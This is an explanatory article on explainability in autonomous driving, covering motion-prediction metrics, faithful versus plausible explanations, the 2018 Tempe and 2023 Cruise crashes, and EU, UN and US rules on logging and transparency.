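# Explainability in autonomous driving: what is required, how attention in motion prediction is read and tested, and how transparency is weighed against safety

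## How a self-driving car decides and what counts as an explanation

Explainability in autonomous driving is the branch of research and engineering that tries to establish why a self-driving car moved as it did, and to explain it in a form useful to people such as an engineer looking for a fault, a passenger after a hard stop, or an investigator after a crash. This is hard because much of the driving now relies on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that training fits to examples. Engineers can inspect every parameter and still not know why the car turned.

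Later calculations also use the following invented scene. The ego vehicle (the self-driving car whose behaviour needs explaining) approaches a junction at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. A lead car is just leaving the junction on the far side. A cyclist is crossing from the right and in two seconds will be in the ego vehicle's lane, some 18 metres ahead. An empty car is parked at the kerb. The ego vehicle slows down. Most people would say that it slowed for the cyclist, as a careful driver may well do, but the software may have slowed for another reason.

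### From sensors to steering

For about two decades, engineers built self-driving cars mainly as a chain of separate programs, or modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. A localisation stage works out where the car is on a stored map. Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. At the junction, the list would hold two cars and a cyclist. Motion prediction forecasts where each of these road users, or agents, will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses the self-driving car's path and speed, and a control stage converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

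*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), divides planning into three layers: choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre (here, whether to yield or carry on) and plotting an exact path that the car can physically drive.

If the ego vehicle had failed to slow, an engineer could check the logs of each stage to see whether the perception list contained the cyclist, whether the forecast had the cyclist crossing the lane, whether the planner considered a path that yields, and whether the brakes followed the command. The fault lies at the first stage where the record goes wrong. Nebot and Berrio Perez name easier debugging as a strength of this modular design, as do Kuznietsov and colleagues. But if the faulty module is a neural network, the engineer can see from the log that it missed the cyclist but can't tell why.

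Companies still had reasons to move away from the chain. Programmers cannot write a rule for every odd situation on the road. In his talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave the example of a car that crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle when the road is empty and the view is clear. The manoeuvre is obviously sensible to a human, but very awkward to express as a formula that weighs puddles against oncoming lanes. He also objected to the hand-off between perception and planning, which he called ill-defined and lossy. A list of objects includes little of the uncertainty about what a shape on the road might be, and the planner may need that information.

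### What an end-to-end model merges

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or, in some designs, directly into steering and acceleration, without separately built stages. Training adjusts every parameter, including those that first process the camera image, to reduce the error in the final driving output. The network therefore forms whatever intermediate quantities reduce that error, and none of them has to correspond to a concept such as "cyclist". According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to an end-to-end model in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software and dropped thousands of lines of hand-written code.

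A pure end-to-end model also leaves no records between the stages. Its log of the junction holds the camera images and the braking command, but no object list in which to look for the cyclist, no forecast to compare with the cyclist's real path, and no set of rejected alternatives. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the loss of interpretability among the significant drawbacks of these systems, with consequences for debugging, verification and safety guarantees.

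Developers can recover some of this by training the network to produce outputs besides the driving one. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists object detection, depth estimation and forecasts of occupied space among the usual choices. Elluswamy said engineers can also prompt Tesla's network for such outputs, and even for a reason in plain language. He added that in the car only the control actions matter and everything else is auxiliary.

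Auxiliary outputs, such as boxes drawn around objects, are limited in what they can show about why a car brakes. In a strict modular chain, the planner uses only the object list and the forecasts, so it cannot have braked for a cyclist who is missing from the list. An auxiliary output is produced alongside the driving output, so the network may draw a perfect box around the cyclist while its braking depends on something else in the image.

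Many systems fall between the two designs, though the label "end-to-end" can obscure this. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo, who uses the term for a way of training in which a network can keep its modules and still be trained as a whole. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of this kind. One component produces objects and road features that engineers can read, along with embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second component, the World Decoder, uses both to forecast what other road users will do and generate paths for the ego vehicle. Engineers can compare the object list with what was actually on the road. But because the decoder also receives the embeddings, a correct list shows that perception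 worked, not which information the decoder used.

Waymo has since argued publicly against the purer designs. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a layer can record which limit a rejected path would have broken, but not why the network proposed that path. Waymo also has a commercial stake in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out that the standards Waymo wants others to meet favour a firm with its long head start.

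### What a motion predictor takes in and puts out

The motion predictor is convenient for studying explanation because it receives identified agents and pieces of road, whereas an end-to-end model receives pixels. A researcher can therefore delete a cyclist from the input and run the model again.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) details the inputs in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which it introduced with more than 100,000 recorded scenes from six US cities. Each agent has a track that gives its position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second. The map uses lines and outlines to show lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps. The dataset also gives each traffic signal's current state and the lanes it controls. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, a public competition built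 on this dataset, the model gets one second of past movement and must predict the positions of up to eight agents over the next eight seconds, at half-second steps.

The prediction model must also give several possible paths for each agent. A car waiting at a stop sign may go straight on or turn, and *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why a planner has to allow for both. Models usually predict six paths, each with a confidence score. The scores matter as much as the paths because a planner that treats every remote possibility as likely will brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

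Ettinger and colleagues also measured how much each kind of input helps. They trained simple predictors with different inputs and compared the average error, in metres, of the best of six predicted vehicle paths over eight seconds. The error was 2.63 with only the vehicle's own history, 1.54 with the road map added, and 1.36 with the interactions between agents added as well. Adding traffic signals reduced it by only another 0.02. Other agents therefore carry useful information in general, which is some reason to expect a trained model to rely on them, but these averages over a whole dataset cannot show whether the cyclist mattered at one junction.

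### How researchers score a prediction

The error in that comparison is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For each predicted path, one takes the distance between the predicted and the true position at every time step and averages the distances. The score is the average for the closest path:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{y}_k^{(t)} - y^{(t)} \right\rVert$$

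Here $y^{(t)}$ is the true position at step $t$, $\hat{y}_k^{(t)}$ is the position on predicted path $k$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a predictor gives just two paths for the ego vehicle at the junction, one that yields to the cyclist and one that continues at 8 metres per second. Positions are metres travelled along the lane.

| Seconds from now | True position | "Yield" path | Error | "Continue" path | Error |
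|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Average | | | 1.0 | | 6.7 |

The minADE is 1.0 metre, and it would be the same even if the model gave the "continue" path, which goes straight through the cyclist, a probability of 0.7 and the "yield" path 0.3. This is because minADE does not depend on the probabilities assigned to the paths. Ettinger and colleagues pointed out this limitation and showed that minADE also improves artificially when a model may submit more guesses.

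Miss rate, a cruder measure, is the share of agents for which no predicted path ends close enough to the true end point. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives the two common definitions of "close enough". Argoverse 2, another public dataset, uses a circle with a radius of 2 metres, so the "yield" path, which ends 1.5 metres from the true end point, counts as a hit. Waymo uses a rectangle that shrinks for slow agents, and an agent moving at 8 metres per second gets about 84 per cent of the full tolerance.

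Negative log-likelihood does take the probabilities into account. The model spreads each path into a cloud of nearby possibilities, and the score depends on how much probability the combined clouds place on what really happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log \sum_{k} p_k \, f_k(y)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of path $k$ and $f_k(y)$ is the density of its cloud at the true path. Lower is better. If the "continue" cloud puts almost nothing on the true path, then cutting the probability of "yield" from 0.3 to 0.01 raises the score by the logarithm of 30, about 3.4. The minADE would not move at all.

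The choice of measure affects any explanation based on it. Knoche and colleagues selected six paths from the same trained network in two ways. When they selected for closeness, the best path ended 1.03 metres from the truth on average and the miss rate was 12.0 per cent. When they selected for coverage, the figures were 1.33 metres and 9.0 per cent. So when a researcher deletes an agent and reports that minADE rose, the finding applies to the best of six predicted paths, and the most probable path may have behaved differently.

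The probabilities also require caution. Wu and colleagues found that they are often uninformative in a common family of predictors, which give low values to ordinary, correct futures and erratic values to near-identical paths. They attribute this to a training rule that corrects only the predicted path closest to the truth and treats similar paths as simply wrong.

### Why predicting the ego vehicle comes close to planning

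A predictor can also forecast the path of the ego vehicle itself, and some of the most useful experiments do this. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked human labellers which road users influenced the ego vehicle, then deleted the others and measured how the ego vehicle's predicted path changed. They studied only the ego vehicle because the camera and lidar recordings show the scene only from its position.

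A planner that learns by imitation has nearly the same task as a motion predictor, because it trains on recorded driving and outputs what the recorded driver would have done next. In Waymo's model, a single decoder does both prediction and planning. Findings about one can therefore apply to the other. If models that predict the ego vehicle's path are found to rely on parked cars, there is reason to test imitation-trained planners for the same reliance.

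Planners resemble predictors only in part. A predictor may spread its forecast across six paths, while a planner must produce one and is usually given the route. Elluswamy cautioned that a model can score very well on recorded data and still drive badly. Waymo points out that the surrounding traffic in a replayed recording does not react to the car. Many developers also add a second phase of training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for safety margins and smoothness. Nebot and Berrio Perez stress that this phase optimises something other than resemblance to human drivers. A result about a predictor is therefore weak evidence about a planner retrained this way.

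### What counts as an explanation

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define an explanation as information, presented intelligibly, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. This deliberately broad definition covers very different kinds of statements. "A car must give way to a cyclist who is already crossing" is what Kuznietsov and colleagues call a justification, because it shows that slowing was good but not how the software decided to slow. "The network slowed because of the cyclist" is a claim, which can be false, about the network's computation.

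An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose that in the training recordings drivers usually slowed when a car ahead was just clearing a junction, and that the network learned to rely on this cue. It would then slow at the invented junction with or without a cyclist. Passengers would find "It slowed for the cyclist" convincing, but it would be wrong. With no lead car in view, the network might not slow for a cyclist at all. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports that learned correlations, which do not necessarily reflect cause and effect, frequently affect the predictions of end-to-end driving models.

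Faithful explanations can also sound absurd. If the parked car really did cause the braking, an engineer needs to know that, even if it sounds odd to a passenger. Faithfulness matters even more to an investigator. Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", a case devised for a United Nations telecommunications body, in which a driverless car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. The vehicle's own account is then most of the evidence, and an account that is convincing but unfaithful could mislead the investigation.

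Transparency is broader than explanation. It covers how much people can see of a system's design, records, performance and reasons. Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that explanation methods alone cannot make a system transparent, because transparency also depends on documentation, common standards and risk assessments. For example, a company that publishes complete crash records becomes more transparent even if it explains none of its cars' braking decisions.

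Explanations also differ in when engineers add them. Engineers compute a post-hoc explanation for a finished model that was not built to give one. A common example is reading a predictor's attention weights, the numbers that govern how much information passes from one input to another. Post-hoc methods suit models already on the road, but their persistent weakness is faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect what the model computed. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against mistaking importance for cause, because one can often change the importance scores without changing the prediction.

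The alternative is to build the model so that people can follow how it works, for instance as a tree of explicit decisions or as a network with a concept layer, whose units stand for named situations such as "close to cyclist". Someone must choose the vocabulary in advance, which takes expert knowledge of driving, and the vocabulary may not cover complicated scenes. Omeiza and colleagues do not expect laypeople to understand a readable model quickly, but they think it makes a plain-language explanation easier to produce. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that a system made entirely of readable parts can still be too large for an auditor to trace from input to output.

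## Working out who needs an explanation and for what

Helping an engineer find a fault, reassuring a passenger and persuading a court may each take a different explanation. Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who ask for explanations into three groups: end users (including passengers, pedestrians and drivers who stand by to take over), technical staff, and regulators and insurers. These groups are too broad to write requirements for, since a passenger and a safety driver in the same car want different things. The table divides them further by the questions they ask.

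| Who asks | Question | Time available | Form that serves | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which fault caused this? | Days or weeks | Logs that can be replayed, and the inputs that changed the output | Repairing the named cause removes the fault on replay |
| Safety driver | Will it fail now? | A few seconds | A sound or light, with a word or two at most | Drivers take over in time, and rarely without need |
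| Passenger | Why did we stop? | Seconds | One plain sentence or a simple picture | Passengers can say correctly what the car reacted to |
| Crash investigator | What did it detect, and when? | Months | A complete timed record and the design documents | An outsider can rebuild the sequence, and other evidence agrees |
| Regulator | Who answers for this, and may the cars keep driving? | Hours to weeks | Everything the company knows, stated outright | Nothing important emerges later that the company already knew |
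| Court | Who is liable for the harm? | Years | Records of testing, warnings and decisions | The court can connect the harm to what someone did or failed to do |

Engineers need explanations because testing has limits. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, points out that nobody can test every situation and that training objectives differ from real-world goals. A model can therefore pass its tests for a bad reason. For example, a network might slow at the invented junction only because the lead car is leaving it.

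Omeiza (2022) argues in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that explanations help investigators when they are comprehensive and faithful, while passengers need simpler ones they can follow. He doubts that heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network, would give a passenger or driver a message clear enough to act on at once.

The need for an explanation also depends on what the person can do. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* therefore treats the need as varying with the driving task, the context and the level of automation. A warning of failure is useful to someone who can brake, but otherwise it is merely frightening. *Explainability in Automated Driving* criticises existing methods for giving causes and effects while neglecting how the person supervising the car thinks and feels.

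### Tempe, 2018: what the car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data and a playback that Uber supplied. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

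| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
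| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal attached to its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, either motionless or moving along the lane beside the car. It also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

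Once the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert until that second had passed, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

This record gave the investigators a good answer to their question. It also helped the engineers, who changed the software to keep past positions when a label changes and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and told investigators that the software would have recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new version included other changes, the result does not show how much any one repair contributed.

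The record gives a weaker explanation of why the label kept changing. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes both the missing "pedestrian" label and the wrong path to the lack of a crosswalk. That explains the path better than the label because, according to the same report, the system could predict a path for someone away from a crosswalk if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. An engineer would still want to know what in the sensor data made the system classify her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

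A better explanation might have made no difference to the safety driver, who was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An alarm might have helped more than an explanation, but Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

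The investigation also did not settle who was liable. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in suits for damages.

### San Francisco, 2023: what the company disclosed

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light (Local News Matters, 2024). The blow threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the car ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

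The car's behaviour could be explained, at least in outline, because it moved off without having detected the woman beneath it. The problem was what Cruise told people. The company's leaders knew the facts by the next morning, according to a summary Cruise published of an inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. Staff had not known about the dragging when they issued the first press statement, but the company never corrected it. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise intended to play the full video in its meetings with regulators and let it "speak for itself", and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part of the video, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

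California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Smith (2024) notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. But the company later admitted to giving NHTSA a false report that left out key details. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

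The accounts of Cruise's intentions conflict. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel said that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. In November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (Hope, 2024, *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report*). A company may settle for many reasons, but an admission against its own interest is stronger evidence than a finding by its own lawyers.

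If a company already had the answer when someone asked for it, the problem was a lack of candour, not a missing explanation. Cruise had the answer, so a direct right to the raw data or a bigger penalty for silence would have helped the regulators, but a method for analysing neural networks would not. If Uber's engineers could not say why the label kept changing even with every log in front of them, then the explanation itself was missing.

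### The general case for explanations

The academic surveys make a broader case for explainability than either crash supports. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) gives psychological reasons (crashes have made people worry about safety), sociotechnical reasons (designers should build around the people who use the cars) and philosophical reasons (an explanation supplies the causal history of an action). It also draws on Burton, Habli and colleagues, who describe a "responsibility gap", where nobody can settle whether a human or the system was responsible for a crash, and a "liability gap", where it is unclear who must compensate the injured.

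Omeiza and colleagues base the need for explanations on accountability and trust. Accountability requires that someone can demand an account and get one they understand. Trust should match what the car can do, because people who trust it too much will use it in situations it cannot handle. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no published requirements specifically for AI in driving, so they worked from general European and American guidelines on trustworthy AI. They conclude that explanation methods are essential to meeting those guidelines but not sufficient.

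Explainability therefore seems to link safety, accountability and public acceptance. The evidence that lets an engineer repair a fault also lets a court identify who should have caught it, and people may accept autonomous cars more readily when companies repair faults and answer for them. Some legal scholars conclude that the law should require these cars to be explainable by design.

The Tempe crash supports the link between safety and accountability, since engineers and investigators used the same logs. The link to acceptance is weaker, because an honest account of that crash gives the public good reason to trust the system less. The surveys also provide stronger evidence that people want explanations than that explanations prevent crashes.

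### The case for results and records

Critics reply that measured safety and good records would meet most of these needs. Mint's *Don't ask AI to explain itself* argues that a network spreads its logic over billions of parameters, so any sentence about it loses most of the detail, and that a model trained to give plausible answers will give a plausible explanation. It proposes that overseers track and test outcomes instead. This objection is strongest against models that explain themselves in words, and weaker against tests in which an engineer deletes a cyclist from the input and measures the change. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, worries about delaying autonomous vehicles, because they could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

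The two crashes give the critics considerable support. The NTSB explained most of the Tempe crash from logs and design rules, and the regulators in San Francisco mainly needed Cruise to disclose what had happened. Courts may not need the model's reasons either. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) recalls the case behind modern negligence law, in which a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer was liable because his bottling process was unsafe, and he was not expected to predict how snails behave. By the same logic, a court would examine a car maker's testing, audits and monitoring. *Explanations for Lawyers* sets out a research programme on what else lawyers need, which is still an open question.

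Results alone would have been a poor guide in Tempe, though. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, yet the system assigned no goal to such a person. Anyone who read the design could have spotted this gap. Statistics also cannot explain a single event, which is what an injured person or a bereaved family wants to understand. Khen Elimelech of King's College London says in The Brighter Side's *Why do self-driving cars crash?* that failure rates indicate how likely another failure is, but not why a car made a specific error. His team's algorithm searches back through the events before a crash for those that caused it.

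How much records can replace explanations depends mostly on how the driving system is designed. Uber's system had separate stages, so it could log a label and a predicted path at every moment, but a pure end-to-end model leaves no such records. Investigators need more explanation of the model itself when a system produces fewer intermediate results.

### A requirement for one use

Existing rules are little help in writing an explainability requirement because, according to guidance from the University of York, they are too general to specify what particular technologies and stakeholders need. A requirement such as "The system shall explain its decisions" is also too general, because no system could clearly fail it.

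Take an engineer who is reviewing a recorded drive and wants to know which road user made the motion predictor forecast that the ego vehicle would slow down. A testable requirement for an explanation tool could read as follows (the thresholds are illustrative):

1. The tool covers every recorded scene in which the most probable predicted path for the ego vehicle loses at least 2 metres per second of speed within three seconds.
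2. Within ten minutes, the tool names one agent or reports "no single agent".
3. A tester deletes each agent in turn, reruns the predictor, and measures how far the most probable path's position at three seconds moves.
4. A named agent is correct if deleting it moves that position by at least 2 metres, and by more than deleting any other agent does. "No single agent" is correct if no deletion moves it by 2 metres.
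5. The tool passes if it is correct in at least 95 of 100 scenes that testers pick at random and keep from its developers.

Suppose the most probable path at the invented junction puts the ego vehicle 13.5 metres along the lane after three seconds. Deleting the cyclist changes this to 14.0 metres, deleting the parked car to 13.6, and deleting the lead car to 22.5. The correct answer is the lead car, because deleting it shifts the position most, by 9 metres. A tool that identifies the cyclist instead fails on this scene, even if its answer sounds sensible.

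A tool could meet the pass mark by getting 95 of 100 random scenes right and still have a true success rate of only about 89 per cent. A tool that always named the nearest agent ahead might also pass if most scenes had an obvious cause, so testers should add scenes in which the obvious answer is wrong. Joint causes are harder to handle. If the cyclist and the lead car would each have slowed the ego vehicle on their own, deleting only one of them changes almost nothing, and testers would mark the tool correct for reporting "no single agent".

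## Finding out what laws and standards require

An engineering team can set itself a requirement like the one for the junction tool. A company that puts cars on public roads also has legal duties, and someone there has to work out whether any of them calls for an explanation of the car's behaviour. The word "transparency" doesn't settle this, because lawmakers use it for several different duties. It helps to sort the duties by what the company must produce:

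- a record of what happened, such as a log showing that the software was driving when the car slowed at the junction
- information for users about what the system can do and when they must take over
- evidence for an authority that the system is safe enough
- reasons for a particular decision, such as "the car slowed because of the cyclist"

Only a duty to give reasons requires a faithful explanation of a model's output, and very few rules impose that duty on self-driving cars. The clearest example is in IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard. Authorities usually obtain reasons by asking for them after something has gone wrong.

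### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging (Article 12), make the output interpretable to the organisations that use the system (Article 13), and let people oversee it effectively (Article 14). Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role. A self-driving system counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess before sale.

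But almost none of this applies directly to cars. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's main law on vehicle type-approval (Regulation 2018/858) and its general vehicle safety law (Regulation 2019/2144). In type-approval, an authority checks a type of vehicle against technical rules before the manufacturer may sell it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote Article 2(2) but kept the exemption. For high-risk systems in these products, only Article 6(1) (which classifies systems as high-risk), a new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply in all cases. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test schemes, also apply, but only where vehicle law has already incorporated the Act's requirements. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 86 do not apply. Article 86 would not cover driving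 anyway, because it is limited to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

The Act may still affect cars indirectly. Article 109 amended the vehicle safety law to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for AI safety components. The Commission could therefore include something like Article 13 in the vehicle approval rules, but the wording does not clearly require it to.

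The exemption also doesn't cover all the AI in the car. Under the 2026 amendment, a system used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A voice assistant that chats with passengers would normally fall outside the exemption and be subject to the Act's general rule that people must know when they are talking to a machine. That rule does not require the assistant to give the true reason for a hard stop.

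Data protection law might also require explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Its drafters gave refused credit applications and online recruitment as examples. A hard stop can injure a passenger, but it is hard to argue that the stop is a decision about that passenger based on personal data.

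The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for vehicles that drive with no human supervision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. According to In Compliance Magazine's *EU Commission Issues Rules for Automated Driving Systems*, the first annex of the 2022 regulation covers the information a manufacturer must supply with its application, and the second sets performance requirements for a range of scenarios. The manufacturer must describe the system's functions and control strategies and support its safety claims with analysis and tests. The vehicle must record events such as emergency manoeuvres and failures, and the manufacturer must report on safety once the vehicles are in use.

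An approval authority therefore learns how the system should decide in general, but a passenger who wants to know why the car stopped on a particular occasion has no right to an explanation equivalent to the one in Article 86.

### The United Nations rules

Many countries take their vehicle rules from a UN forum known as WP.29. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. These cars need a "data storage system for automated driving", which records the times when the lane-keeping system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. The log mainly helps establish whether the human or the software was driving. An ordinary event data recorder, by contrast, stores physical details of a crash, such as speed and airbag deployment.

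In June 2026 WP.29 went much further and approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explained that countries adopted identical rules in two votes, one under each of two agreements with overlapping memberships. One version is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's type-approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

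Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027.

The new rules depend heavily on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) show that the drafters relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests. The summary of the global technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists validation by simulation, on test tracks and on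 real roads, but no duty to explain individual manoeuvres.

An assessor may still examine the reasons for a car's behavior when reviewing the safety case. If the manufacturer argues that its planner yields because it detects cyclists, the assessor can ask for evidence that detection causes the yielding. But the manufacturer could avoid the question by citing only results, for example that the car yielded in 10,000 varied tests.

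The recording duties are more concrete. An April 2026 correction listed by GlobalAutoRegs made camera images mandatory for the seven seconds before and the seven seconds after a triggering event. These images would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, but alone they would not have shown the changing labels.

Draft guidance proposed in May 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs mentions ambient lighting, warning symbols and dashboard colour changes as ways to keep users informed enough to take over. These signals help users act in time, but they don't explain what the model did.

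### The United States

The United States does not require federal approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. In July 2026 NHTSA said it was speeding up work on performance standards for automated driving. These standards will not be binding unless the agency finalizes them, and a performance standard would normally test how a car behaves, not the reasons for its behavior.

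The main federal duty is crash reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or shortly before. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report serious crashes and can report many minor ones monthly. The form includes a narrative of what happened, parts of which the company may claim as confidential. It does not require the company to find out why its model produced the manoeuvre. But if NHTSA suspects a defect, it can open an investigation and compel the company to answer questions, including about causes.

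Baker (2026) explains in *Track 1A Decision* that California also requires a company to have two permits, one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive on public roads and one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. State law requires the car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

The DMV's 2018 rules for test vehicles came fairly close to requiring companies to give reasons. Each time the software gave up control, or a test driver took over for safety, the company had to describe the cause in language a non-technical person could understand. But companies often filed stock phrases about a "perception discrepancy", which identified the part of the software that failed but not what caused it to fail.

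The CPUC's rules cover passenger service. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* describes trip-level reports on collisions, traffic citations and "stoppage events", and a one-day deadline for sending collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA. Companies that apply to run a commercial driverless service must also publish their operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the car may drive itself, which gives the public some idea of what the system can do.

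### A blackout and a trade secret

These duties don't determine who may see the data, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. The CPUC was already rewriting its rules for driverless passenger services, and on 6 January its administrative law judge, Robert Mason, asked how many cars had stopped, for how long, and why.

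Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for Waymo, explained the cause at a public hearing three days later. According to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

But Stoddard would not give the number of stoppages. He did not have the final figure that day, and he also argued that it was a trade secret, because a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights to work out how Waymo was using its fleet. When Mason asked whether even a bare number, such as 75 cars, would be confidential, Stoddard said it would. Mason pointed out that the Commission had not ruled on that claim. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported sceptical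 chuckles from the audience.

Stoddard said Waymo had already given preliminary information to CPUC staff and the DMV in confidence. The dispute was over what the public and the city could see.

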